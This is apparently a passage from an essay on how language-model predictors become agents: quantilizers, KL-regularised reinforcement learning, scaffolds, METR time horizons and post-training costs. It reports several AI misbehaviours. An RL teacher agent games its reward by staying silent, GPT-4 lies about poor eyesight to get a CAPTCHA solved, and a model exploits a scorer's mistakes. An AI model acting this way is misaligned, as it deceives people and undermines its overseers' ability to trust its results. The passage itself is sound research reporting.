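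The bound is much weaker when an agent makes many decisions in a row, and Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer picks from the top 1 percent at each of 100 moves, each choice can make a move 100 times as likely, so a sequence of 100 moves can become 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, times as likely. That factor is just enough to raise Bengio's probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰ to near certainty. The step-by-step selection that lets a planner win at Go can also produce a disaster that a person would almost never cause.

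A quantilizer's results also depend on its starting collection. If ordinary human actions include some very harmful ones, even a small multiple of their harm is too much. *When to use quantilization* argues that, in one of the cases it models, quantilizing is the best choice only when some fairly common actions do much better than average, and that copying people is better otherwise.

Quantilizers help a cautious person turn a predictor into a planner and keep the result fairly ordinary, but they do little to stop a careless person, who can change "pick from the best 100" to "pick the best" by editing one line.

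### The teacher who said nothing

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning often take a similar precaution by limiting or penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and the original text predictor. The predictor learned from people, so developers hope that a model that stays close to it will also stay close to what people would do.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this may fail. Suppose the people in the training data would never take some action, but the predictor hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 percent. A trained agent that takes the action 1 percent of the time has zero divergence from the predictor but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes does what they never would.

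Their main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, the idealised predictor that AIXI uses. It gives more weight to shorter programs. Suppose one program describes how people behave. A slightly longer program could describe people who behave the same way until some unprecedented event, such as the first day above 50 degrees in their city, and from then on choose whichever actions earn the most reward. No data from before the event can distinguish the two programs, so the predictor must give the longer one some weight.

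How much weight depends on the number of extra bits in the longer program. Cohen and colleagues prove that, once the event has happened, some policy achieves nearly the highest possible expected reward while its total divergence from the predictor, in bits, is less than

K(*U*) + K(*E*) + K(*vξ*) + *d*

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes something, *U* is the goal, and *E* is the event. The term with *vξ* covers a number the program needs to set its target for the reward, and *d* is the code for a search tree and a few rules. Because the planner is a short program, it's easy to add, and an ideal predictor can't assign planning a very low probability.

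Suppose the extra code takes 100 bits. These bits are counted only once, so over a million actions they average 0.0001 bits per action, which would hardly count against a limit on each action's divergence. More training data helps very little. Every event people experience becomes part of the data, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Researchers tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on the same model learned to write the teacher's. The agent earned more reward when an automatic scorer rated the student's replies as more positive. Over a conversation of 256 tokens, the agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

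With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and because empty turns were short, more of them fit into the conversation. The first few silences used most of the allowance. Once the conversation had a pattern of silence, the original model assigned high probability to more of it, so staying silent used almost none of what remained. The teacher with 10 nats tried the same thing with moderate success.

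Best-of-n would have to sample about 60,000 whole conversations to reach a limit of 10 nats. Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in probability, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare transcripts, it rated the original model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of comparisons.

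The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple, unusual behaviour with little penalty. It doesn't test whether the best ways of earning reward are simple in general, and the theorem applies to a predictor that no computer can run. For LawZero, the theorem matters less when people only ask its predictor for facts than when someone uses a predictor of human behaviour to restrain an agent. An ideal predictor remains uncertain about what people might do in new situations, and the agent can exploit that uncertainty.

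Cohen and colleagues propose restraining the agent with a more pessimistic imitator. It considers several plausible descriptions of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the descriptions is correct, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people being imitated. Requests for help become rare over time. However, this imitator is also an idealisation, and Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build a practical version.

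## Running a language model in a loop with tools and memory

A delivery schedule is finished once the model has written it, so a company can generate 100 schedules and keep the best. In other jobs, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, someone repairing a shop's website has to read the first error message before deciding what to change. A scaffold lets a language model do this kind of work by calling it repeatedly and giving it the result of each action.

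### Five steps and a text file

A minimal scaffold is a short program that keeps a text file:

1. It writes the goal at the top of the file, such as "Find out why customers can't pay, and fix it", followed by a list of the commands the model may use.
2. It sends the whole file to the model and asks for the next command.
3. It runs that command on the computer.
4. It adds the command and its result to the end of the file.
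5. It goes back to step 2, unless the model has written "finished" or the budget has run out.

A programmer can write this loop in a few dozen lines. The file is the model's memory and the commands are its tools, which might search the web, send emails or make payments. On a long job the file outgrows what the model can read at once, so the program needs a way to shorten it or store notes elsewhere. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI agents, uses one such loop, ReAct, for many of its measurements.

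The program runs whatever command the model writes without comparing it with other actions, so any planning happens inside the model or in the text it produces. If the model is a pure text predictor, the next command is its prediction of what a person doing this job would type.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks hobbyists were running it in loops. The best-known program, AutoGPT, gave GPT-4 internet access and had it split a goal into subtasks, order them, store them in memory and carry them out. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) reports that AutoGPT was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub that April. The program could keep GPT-4 working on one goal for a long time, but it often repeated itself or strayed from the goal without finishing.

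OpenAI had already arranged for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, to test whether GPT-4 could act on its own. According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the center put early versions of GPT-4 in a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In one exercise, with some help from the testers, it got a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out) by claiming to have poor eyesight. But the testers found it ineffective at the main task of copying itself to new computers and gathering resources without help.

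Later that year, Megan Kinniment and colleagues from the same group, which became METR, tested four agents on a wider set of tasks. Davidson and colleagues report that the agents could find a password in a computer's files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. Agents built for one kind of job did better. A chemistry agent made from several copies of GPT-4 could take a request such as "Synthesize ibuprofen", look up a procedure and write the code for a liquid-handling robot.

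### Ninety-nine percent, a hundred times

Suppose a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the job. It will finish a 100-step job about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 500-step job less than 1 percent of the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord found a similar pattern in METR's data. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had timed people on a collection of mostly technical tasks and then given the tasks to AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple rule fits the results about as well as METR's own curve. The rule is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is then

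2^(−*t*/*h*)

where *h* is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6 percent of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length of the task squares the success rate.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The rule predicts that it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error. By the same rule, a shop owner who could accept only one failure in 100 would have to limit this agent to jobs that take a person no more than 51 seconds.

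Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing one part fails the whole, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. If the model that is 99 percent reliable at each step corrected nine out of ten of its errors, it would finish the 100-step job 90 percent of the time instead of 37. Kwa and colleagues read transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better than a late-2023 version of GPT-4 at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

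In 2026 Ord changed his mind about the constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates decline as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curves can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks, whatever their length, give the agent a 1 percent chance of failing per minute, and the other half give it a 10 percent chance. The agent fails 5.5 percent of one-minute tasks. But its success rate is only about 1.5 percent lower on 31-minute tasks than on 30-minute tasks, because at that length it already fails nearly all of the harder ones. The failure rate therefore appears to fall even though it is constant within each task.

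When GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So some of what looks like random failure is a fixed inability to do certain tasks, which retrying doesn't help.

Zhao used repeated runs to test five leading models in METR's older data. The results are evidence against a constant or falling failure rate, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with the data. They might also mean that human working time is an imprecise measure of how hard a task is for an AI. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents making business decisions, also found that the risk of failure grew over long runs. Researchers still disagree about how the risk changes during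 a task, but on any of these accounts an agent needs very high reliability at each step to finish a long task.

### Measuring a loop in training compute

Although the loops of 2023 disappointed many users, they could do things that a model alone couldn't. Davidson and colleagues estimated the benefit of scaffolds and other techniques that developers apply after the main training. They expressed each technique's benefit as a *compute-equivalent gain*. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved a model's score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

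One example from Davidson and colleagues is LATS, an agent that writes code, tests it, and searches through a tree of possible next attempts. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 running in LATS beat GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 had used ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so by their estimate LATS improved GPT-3.5's results more than a tenfold increase in training compute would have.

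| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting it to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
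| LATS | Over 10 on programming problems | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and the extra training typically took less than 1 percent of the original compute. GPT-4's training compute cost an estimated $50 million, so 1 percent would be $500,000. Some techniques took less than 0.01 percent, or $5,000. These figures leave out the programmers' time.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They took scores from papers that tested different techniques on different tasks, and they found a smaller gain from step-by-step reasoning in more recent models. Developers have since trained models to reason and use tools by default, so adding either one to a current model would improve it much less. The measure also can't be applied to a job like the ibuprofen synthesis, which a bare model can't do. A gain of 10 on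 short programming problems is weak evidence about whether a loop can finish a long job.

### From an hour to a working week

METR measures agents' ability to do long tasks mainly by their *50 percent time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. (The agent usually works several times faster than a person.) The horizon was 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 that August. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports that it had reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by March 2026. METR had so few long tasks that the 95 percent confidence interval for this estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

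METR then added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

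Equal proportional increases in an AI's time horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The horizons also come mainly from self-contained technical tasks that a program can score. METR's update included some work that needs judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

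Company data support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with figures from inside OpenAI and Google on the tasks their employees give to AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. At the research group Epoch AI, Hong tested six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Loops now work far better than they did in 2023, but the improvement is clearest on jobs where the agent can check its progress.

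### The same model in different loops

Better models and better scaffolds could both explain the progress since 2023. METR separated the two effects by running the same model in two scaffolds. It tried Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in METR's own Triframe. Claude Code and Codex give the model much longer instructions and encourage it to keep to-do lists. Before each action in Triframe, one call to the model gives advice, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Triframe then runs the highest-rated action, which applies best-of-n sampling to every step.

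METR resampled its results to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Two equally good scaffolds would each lead in about half of the samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues instead that much of the recent gain in everyday usefulness came from Claude Code and Codex, not from better models. METR's comparison doesn't rule this out, because its agents worked alone, while people who use Claude Code often check on it and correct it.

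A scaffold can also limit a model's performance. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9 percent with an adapter for its provider. The model's effort settings may have differed too. These results are compatible if a model needs a suitable loop but gains little from making that loop more elaborate.

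Someone who wants such a loop doesn't have to write it, because programmers have published many agent programs since AutoGPT. A loop that exchanges text with one model can usually do the same with another. METR didn't optimise ReAct or Triframe for any one family of models, and its published horizons cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, as well as open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Some developers restrict outside agent software on their own services, but those limits don't apply to models that people run themselves.

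### What a stronger predictor would change

The time horizon METR measured grew about twelvefold from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6. METR mostly used its own simple scaffolds throughout, so most of that growth must have come from the models. But developers improved the models in two ways at once, by making them better predictors and by training them to act, including with reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The horizons don't show how much each contributed. A direct test would be to run the same model in the same loop before and after it is trained to act.

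If the text file already contains a clumsy mistake, the person typing is probably not very good at the job. A model that hasn't been trained to act may then make another mistake, because that may be an accurate prediction of the person's next command. Training to act rewards the model for recovering from the mistake instead.

The failures of 2023 show that a loop can't supply reliability that the model lacks. They are weaker evidence about pure predictors, because OpenAI had already fine-tuned GPT-4 to follow instructions. They also don't show how far the same loop could get with a better model. An agent that makes an error it can't recover from on one step in 100 has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. If the rate falls to one step in 10,000, it has an even chance of finishing about 6,900 steps with the same program.

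A predictor like LawZero's, which estimates whether statements are true, could be used to choose among commands written by an ordinary language model. To repair the shop's website, the language model could propose ten commands. The program would have the predictor estimate how likely the repair would be to succeed if each one were run, then run the command with the highest probability. This is Triframe with the predictor as the rater. As with the moves in Go, checking every step could make a long job feasible even when many proposed commands are bad, provided the predictor very rarely approves a bad one.

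## Training a predictor further to act

Sampling and scaffolds leave a model's parameters unchanged. Someone who can change the parameters can also fine-tune the model until it acts well with little help from outside software. Developers mainly do this by training the model to copy records of successful work, or by letting it practise on tasks and rewarding success.

### Copying and practising

Imitation uses the same training procedure as pretraining, on different text. Suppose a travel company has a thousand transcripts in which a travel agent searched for flights, compared hotels and put together a trip within the customer's budget. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token the agent wrote. The model is still predicting text, but now only text written by a competent travel agent.

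The company needs good transcripts, but *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to the answer. A model that copies only polished solutions gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

Developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning, which needs only tasks and a way to check the results, not transcripts to imitate. For *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026), researchers had a large model attempt 5,000 trip-planning tasks and kept the 1,198 transcripts that were successful and correctly formatted. Smaller models, with up to 7 billion parameters, were trained to imitate these transcripts, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 other tasks, in each of which they could use a search or booking tool up to 60 times. Sixteen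 GPUs were enough to train the largest of these models.

### Sixteen attempts at one function

The Chinese company DeepSeek used GRPO, the method that Karan and Du compared with sampling, to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a pretrained text predictor, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Here is one update on an invented coding task, a function that finds clashes in a list of room bookings:

1. The model writes 16 versions of the function. It samples each token at random, so the versions differ.
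2. A program runs each version on a set of test cases. A version that passes them all gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. Suppose four pass.
3. The training program calculates each version's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the four good versions get +1.73 and the twelve bad ones get −0.58.
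4. The training program adjusts the parameters to make every token in the good versions more likely and every token in the bad versions less likely, in proportion to the advantage. One limit restricts how far a single update can go, and a penalty keeps the model close to a recent copy of itself.

The slightly changed model then attempts new tasks. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero equally for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. Each training step used 32 questions, with about 16 answers to each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, so R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers.

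The method credits every token in a successful program equally, including those in a pointless comment. This evens out over many updates, because pointless comments turn up in failed programs too.

If all 16 attempts at a task fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has only a 1.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the predictor can already sometimes do, which is why researchers disagree about how much it adds.

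### What 101,000 GPU hours bought

This training included no worked solutions, but R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to revisit and correct earlier steps.

Guo and colleagues report that training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. That is 3.6 percent of the cost of training the base model, which took 2,788,000 GPU hours and $5.576 million, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The finished product, DeepSeek-R1, needed further training to make it readable and generally helpful. Training both R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 cost $294,000, or 5.3 percent of the base model's cost.

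So little training probably didn't teach the model mathematics from scratch. Guo and colleagues conclude that the base model already had substantial potential for complex reasoning. But its training text contained a good deal of worked reasoning, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models, so it wasn't purely a predictor of human writing. A predictor trained on older text might need more practice.

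The low price also applies only to certain tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on questions with short, checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, programming and logic. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, R1 solved 49.2 percent of the problems and DeepSeek's earlier chat model solved 42.0 percent. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software tasks, because these take too long to check.

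### Right at least once in 256 tries

If training only brings out existing ability, the base model should be able to solve the same problems when it gets more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on models from several families. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Alibaba model with GRPO on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

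| Training steps | Correct on a single attempt | Correct at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the model ended up able to solve slightly fewer problems.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, and training changes this to 90 percent on the first and zero on the second. Its average on a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 percent. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one could solve only the first.

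The same pattern appeared in programming and in geometry problems with diagrams. One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all among those 23.

A base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read its reasoning on problems it rarely got right. In a set of school word problems, the model reached the correct answer through valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had solved. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where a solution has to pass every test.

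These results are strong for short problems, but the training ran for only 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for much longer would overtake the base model. They also didn't test agents that act, see what happens and act again, though they suggest that training models this way might teach them something new.

Training makes a large difference to an agent even if it adds no new solutions. Someone with 256 answers to a mathematics problem still has to find the right one, and an agent moving money or editing a live website may get only one attempt.

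### Steering the untrained model

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal workings of nine base models with those of versions that developers had trained to reason at length. Four of the trained versions had learned by reinforcement learning alone, four by copying DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and one by both.

The researchers sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step. For each kind, they found a pattern of internal activity that pushed the base model toward that kind of step. They then ran the two models side by side. When both predicted the same next token, the program used that token. When they disagreed, the program used the trained model's internal activity to choose a kind of step, added the matching pattern to the base model's activity, and let the base model write the token.

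In the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, steering closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base model and the trained one, although the program steered only about 5 to 12 percent of the tokens. The largest base model, with 32 billion parameters, got 69.5 percent of school word problems right without steering and 95.5 percent with it, while the trained model got 97.2 percent. Steering in random directions made the base model worse, so the improvement wasn't just an effect of disturbing it.

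Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has. But for the two largest models trained this way, steering closed only about half the gap on the harder mathematics problems, a shortfall hidden by their average. The other half might reflect new skills or existing ones that such simple steering can't reach. All the tests used short mathematics problems, with answers of at most 2,048 tokens.

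The method also needs the trained model to run the whole time to decide when to steer, so it isn't a low-compute way to get a planner. Karan and Du's sampling method involves no training and came close to reinforcement learning's results, so it is better evidence that someone can bring out a predictor's reasoning without a trained model to guide it.

### What imitation adds

Steering closed only 11 percent of the gap in the pairs trained by imitation. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. Both papers conclude that imitating a stronger model can teach new ways of reasoning.

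The copying can be very brief. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The resulting model beat o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on competition mathematics, partly because added software made it keep reasoning when it would have stopped. Venhoff and colleagues cite findings that training on a single well-chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning, and that a very small change to the parameters recovered 73 to 90 percent of a trained model's performance.

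A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so *s1* suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed. It had also already been trained to follow instructions, and it was trained with a teacher model that could already reason well. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much training it takes to copy a planner than of how much it takes to make the first one.

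DeepSeek did the same on a larger scale. It fine-tuned six Alibaba and Meta models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning generated by a model it had trained by reinforcement learning. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and each model made up to three passes through them, so each trained on at most 13 billion tokens. DeepSeek's own base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many.

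### When bringing out becomes adding

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. They found that it could solve some tasks that the starting model failed on every attempt. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues' conclusion. (A curriculum is a planned order of tasks, usually from easy to hard.) An essay from Epoch AI claims more generally that further reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however much computation they used to answer.

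This disagreement is partly about what it means for a predictor to "already have" an ability. Yue and colleagues count only what a model can do in a realistic number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024, because even random typing would produce a correct solution given enough attempts.

Suppose a job has ten steps and a predictor gets each one right 10 percent of the time. It will complete the whole job about once in ten billion attempts, so nobody would see it succeed. If a developer then trains it on the steps separately until it gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it will complete the job about 35 percent of the time. The training only made existing behaviour more likely, but by any practical test the predictor has gained a new ability.

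This would explain why the "bringing out" results come from short problems, where a few hundred attempts can show what a base model can do. It also suggests that the distinction matters less for long agent work, where a base model may know how to do every step and still never finish. In practice, the argument about withholding planners depends on how much training it takes to get from knowing the steps to finishing the task.

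### The same loss, different scores

METR's time horizons couldn't separate the effects of better prediction from those of training to act, but newer figures come closer. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability.

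OpenAI's models differ even more. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the same loss, about 0.904, for GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 was a better predictor, with a loss of 0.876, but scored lower than o1, at 137. The later reasoning model o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902.

Anthropic didn't test all the models with the same settings, so small differences mean little. The large ones are good evidence that training after pretraining can greatly improve what a model does while its underlying ability to predict text stays the same. They show that someone who has a predictor can make it much more capable without first building a better one, though they don't settle whether the model already had those abilities before the further training. Kaplan's article responds to a proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining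 loss. Radar Digital reports that he warned such limits could push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

### Ninety-three minutes an attempt

Leading companies now spend far more on this training than DeepSeek did in 2025. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk on 20 November, Lambert (2026) shows estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their computing power. Between early 2024 and late 2026, the estimated share for reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining rose from 5 to 55 percent, while pretraining's share fell from 67 to 7 percent.

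These latest estimates of the share cover whole companies, including experiments and models that nobody will release. One pretrained model can also be the starting point for several rounds of later training. The ratio of 55 to 7 therefore doesn't mean that turning a given predictor into an agent costs eight times as much as training the predictor.

The software company Cursor said it used more computation on reinforcement learning for its programming agent Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Digital Applied is a marketing agency, so this is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's published accounts.

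Long tasks explain much of the growth. Lambert shows data from Microsoft on a million practice attempts made in one day. The median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science questions, which the model answered in one turn, and 93 minutes for software engineering, where it took 249 turns. At those rates, 16 attempts at one software task take about 25 hours of running time in total, compared with less than two hours for a mathematics question.

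Reinforcement learning also uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that GPUs run at 15 to 35 percent of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same number of arithmetic operations takes twice as much GPU time in reinforcement learning.

Someone also has to build the tasks and the checks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments over the following year. Where no program can check the result, developers often have another model score it, and the model in training may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. DeepSeek saw this when it rewarded answers that a second model rated as helpful. The ratings kept rising while the model in training got worse at competitive programming.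 DeepSeek limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round.

An accurate general predictor would make this part easier. The delivery company could use the predictor's estimates to choose among half-finished schedules, and a developer could use the same kind of estimate as a reward in training.

### What it costs to add a planner

The fractions differ mainly by the length of the tasks and by whether there is already an agent to copy:

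| Training | Tasks | Cost compared with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a model that already reasons well (*s1*, DeepSeek's smaller models) | Mostly short mathematics and programming problems | Well under 1% |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero | Short problems with checkable answers | 3.6% |
| All the training for DeepSeek-R1 | The same, plus general requests | 5.3% |
| Reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 | Programming as an agent | Over 100% |

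A reasonable estimate for the cost of this further training ranges from under 1 percent to somewhat more than 100 percent of the cost of training the predictor. Published accounts strongly support a figure of about 5 percent for short problems with checkable answers. The upper end is much less certain, because the companies that train the best agents don't publish their costs. Searching or running a loop around an unchanged predictor requires no further training, but it needs more computation for each decision and a predictor good enough to make it work.

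The lower percentages also leave out a lot of spending. DeepSeek's totals exclude its preparatory experiments on a smaller model. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open language model, reports repeating each stage of later training to find good settings. For the imitation stage, the team tried four learning rates (which set the size of each adjustment), each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. At $2 per GPU hour, choosing this one setting cost about $74,000.

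*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that the reinforcement learning for MiniMax-M1, another large Chinese model, took three weeks on 512 GPUs and cost $530,000. That is more than twice what R1-Zero cost.

Even a small percentage of the cost of training a more capable predictor is a lot of money. Radar Digital reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic that this includes reinforcement learning. Performing 10²⁶ operations would cost about $225 million on the type of GPU DeepSeek used, rented at $2 an hour and running at a quarter of its peak speed. If a predictor cost that much, 5 percent would be about $11 million, which an established company could pay but few university groups or individuals could. If long agent tasks needed as many operations as the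 predictor itself, training on them would cost about $450 million, since reinforcement learning uses the GPUs half as efficiently. Only a few dozen companies and governments could consider spending that, and they would also need the practice tasks, the engineers and a copy of the predictor.

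## The economic pressure toward agents

Training a capable predictor further to act can cost millions of dollars, and nobody will pay that unless an agent is worth more to them than the predictor alone. Gwern gives two reasons to expect that it would be. The economic argument is that people will pay more for a system that delivers results than for one that gives advice. The intelligence argument is that a system able to choose what to study, what to compute and which experiments to run will learn more than a system that can't.

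Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. A company might replace its staff with an agent that was no smarter than a predictor, and a laboratory with no staff to replace might still want an agent that learns faster.

### Ten minutes of work and ten of review

People usually want a prediction so that they can act on it. Gwern gives the example of a share that is worth buying for only a few microseconds. Even excellent advice to buy it is useless to an investor, because the chance will be gone before anyone can read the advice. Gwern also points to YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a person would watch to choosing recommendations by reinforcement learning.

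Keeping a person in charge of the final step also limits how much anyone gains from a faster AI. Suppose a bank's AI spends 10 minutes gathering the documents for a loan application and drafting a decision, and a loan officer then spends 10 minutes reviewing the draft. *Amdahl's law*, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* )

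Here *p* is the share of the original time that the part took, and *s* is how many times faster that part has become. The AI's work took half of the 20 minutes, so *p* is 0.5. The overall speed-up never exceeds 2, however large *s* gets.

| AI's speed | Applications the officer reviews | Average time per application | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | All | 20 minutes | None |
| 100 times faster | All | 10 minutes 6 seconds | 1.98 times |
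| Instant | All | 10 minutes | 2 times |
| 100 times faster | One in ten | 1 minute 6 seconds | 18 times |
| 100 times faster | None | 6 seconds | 200 times |

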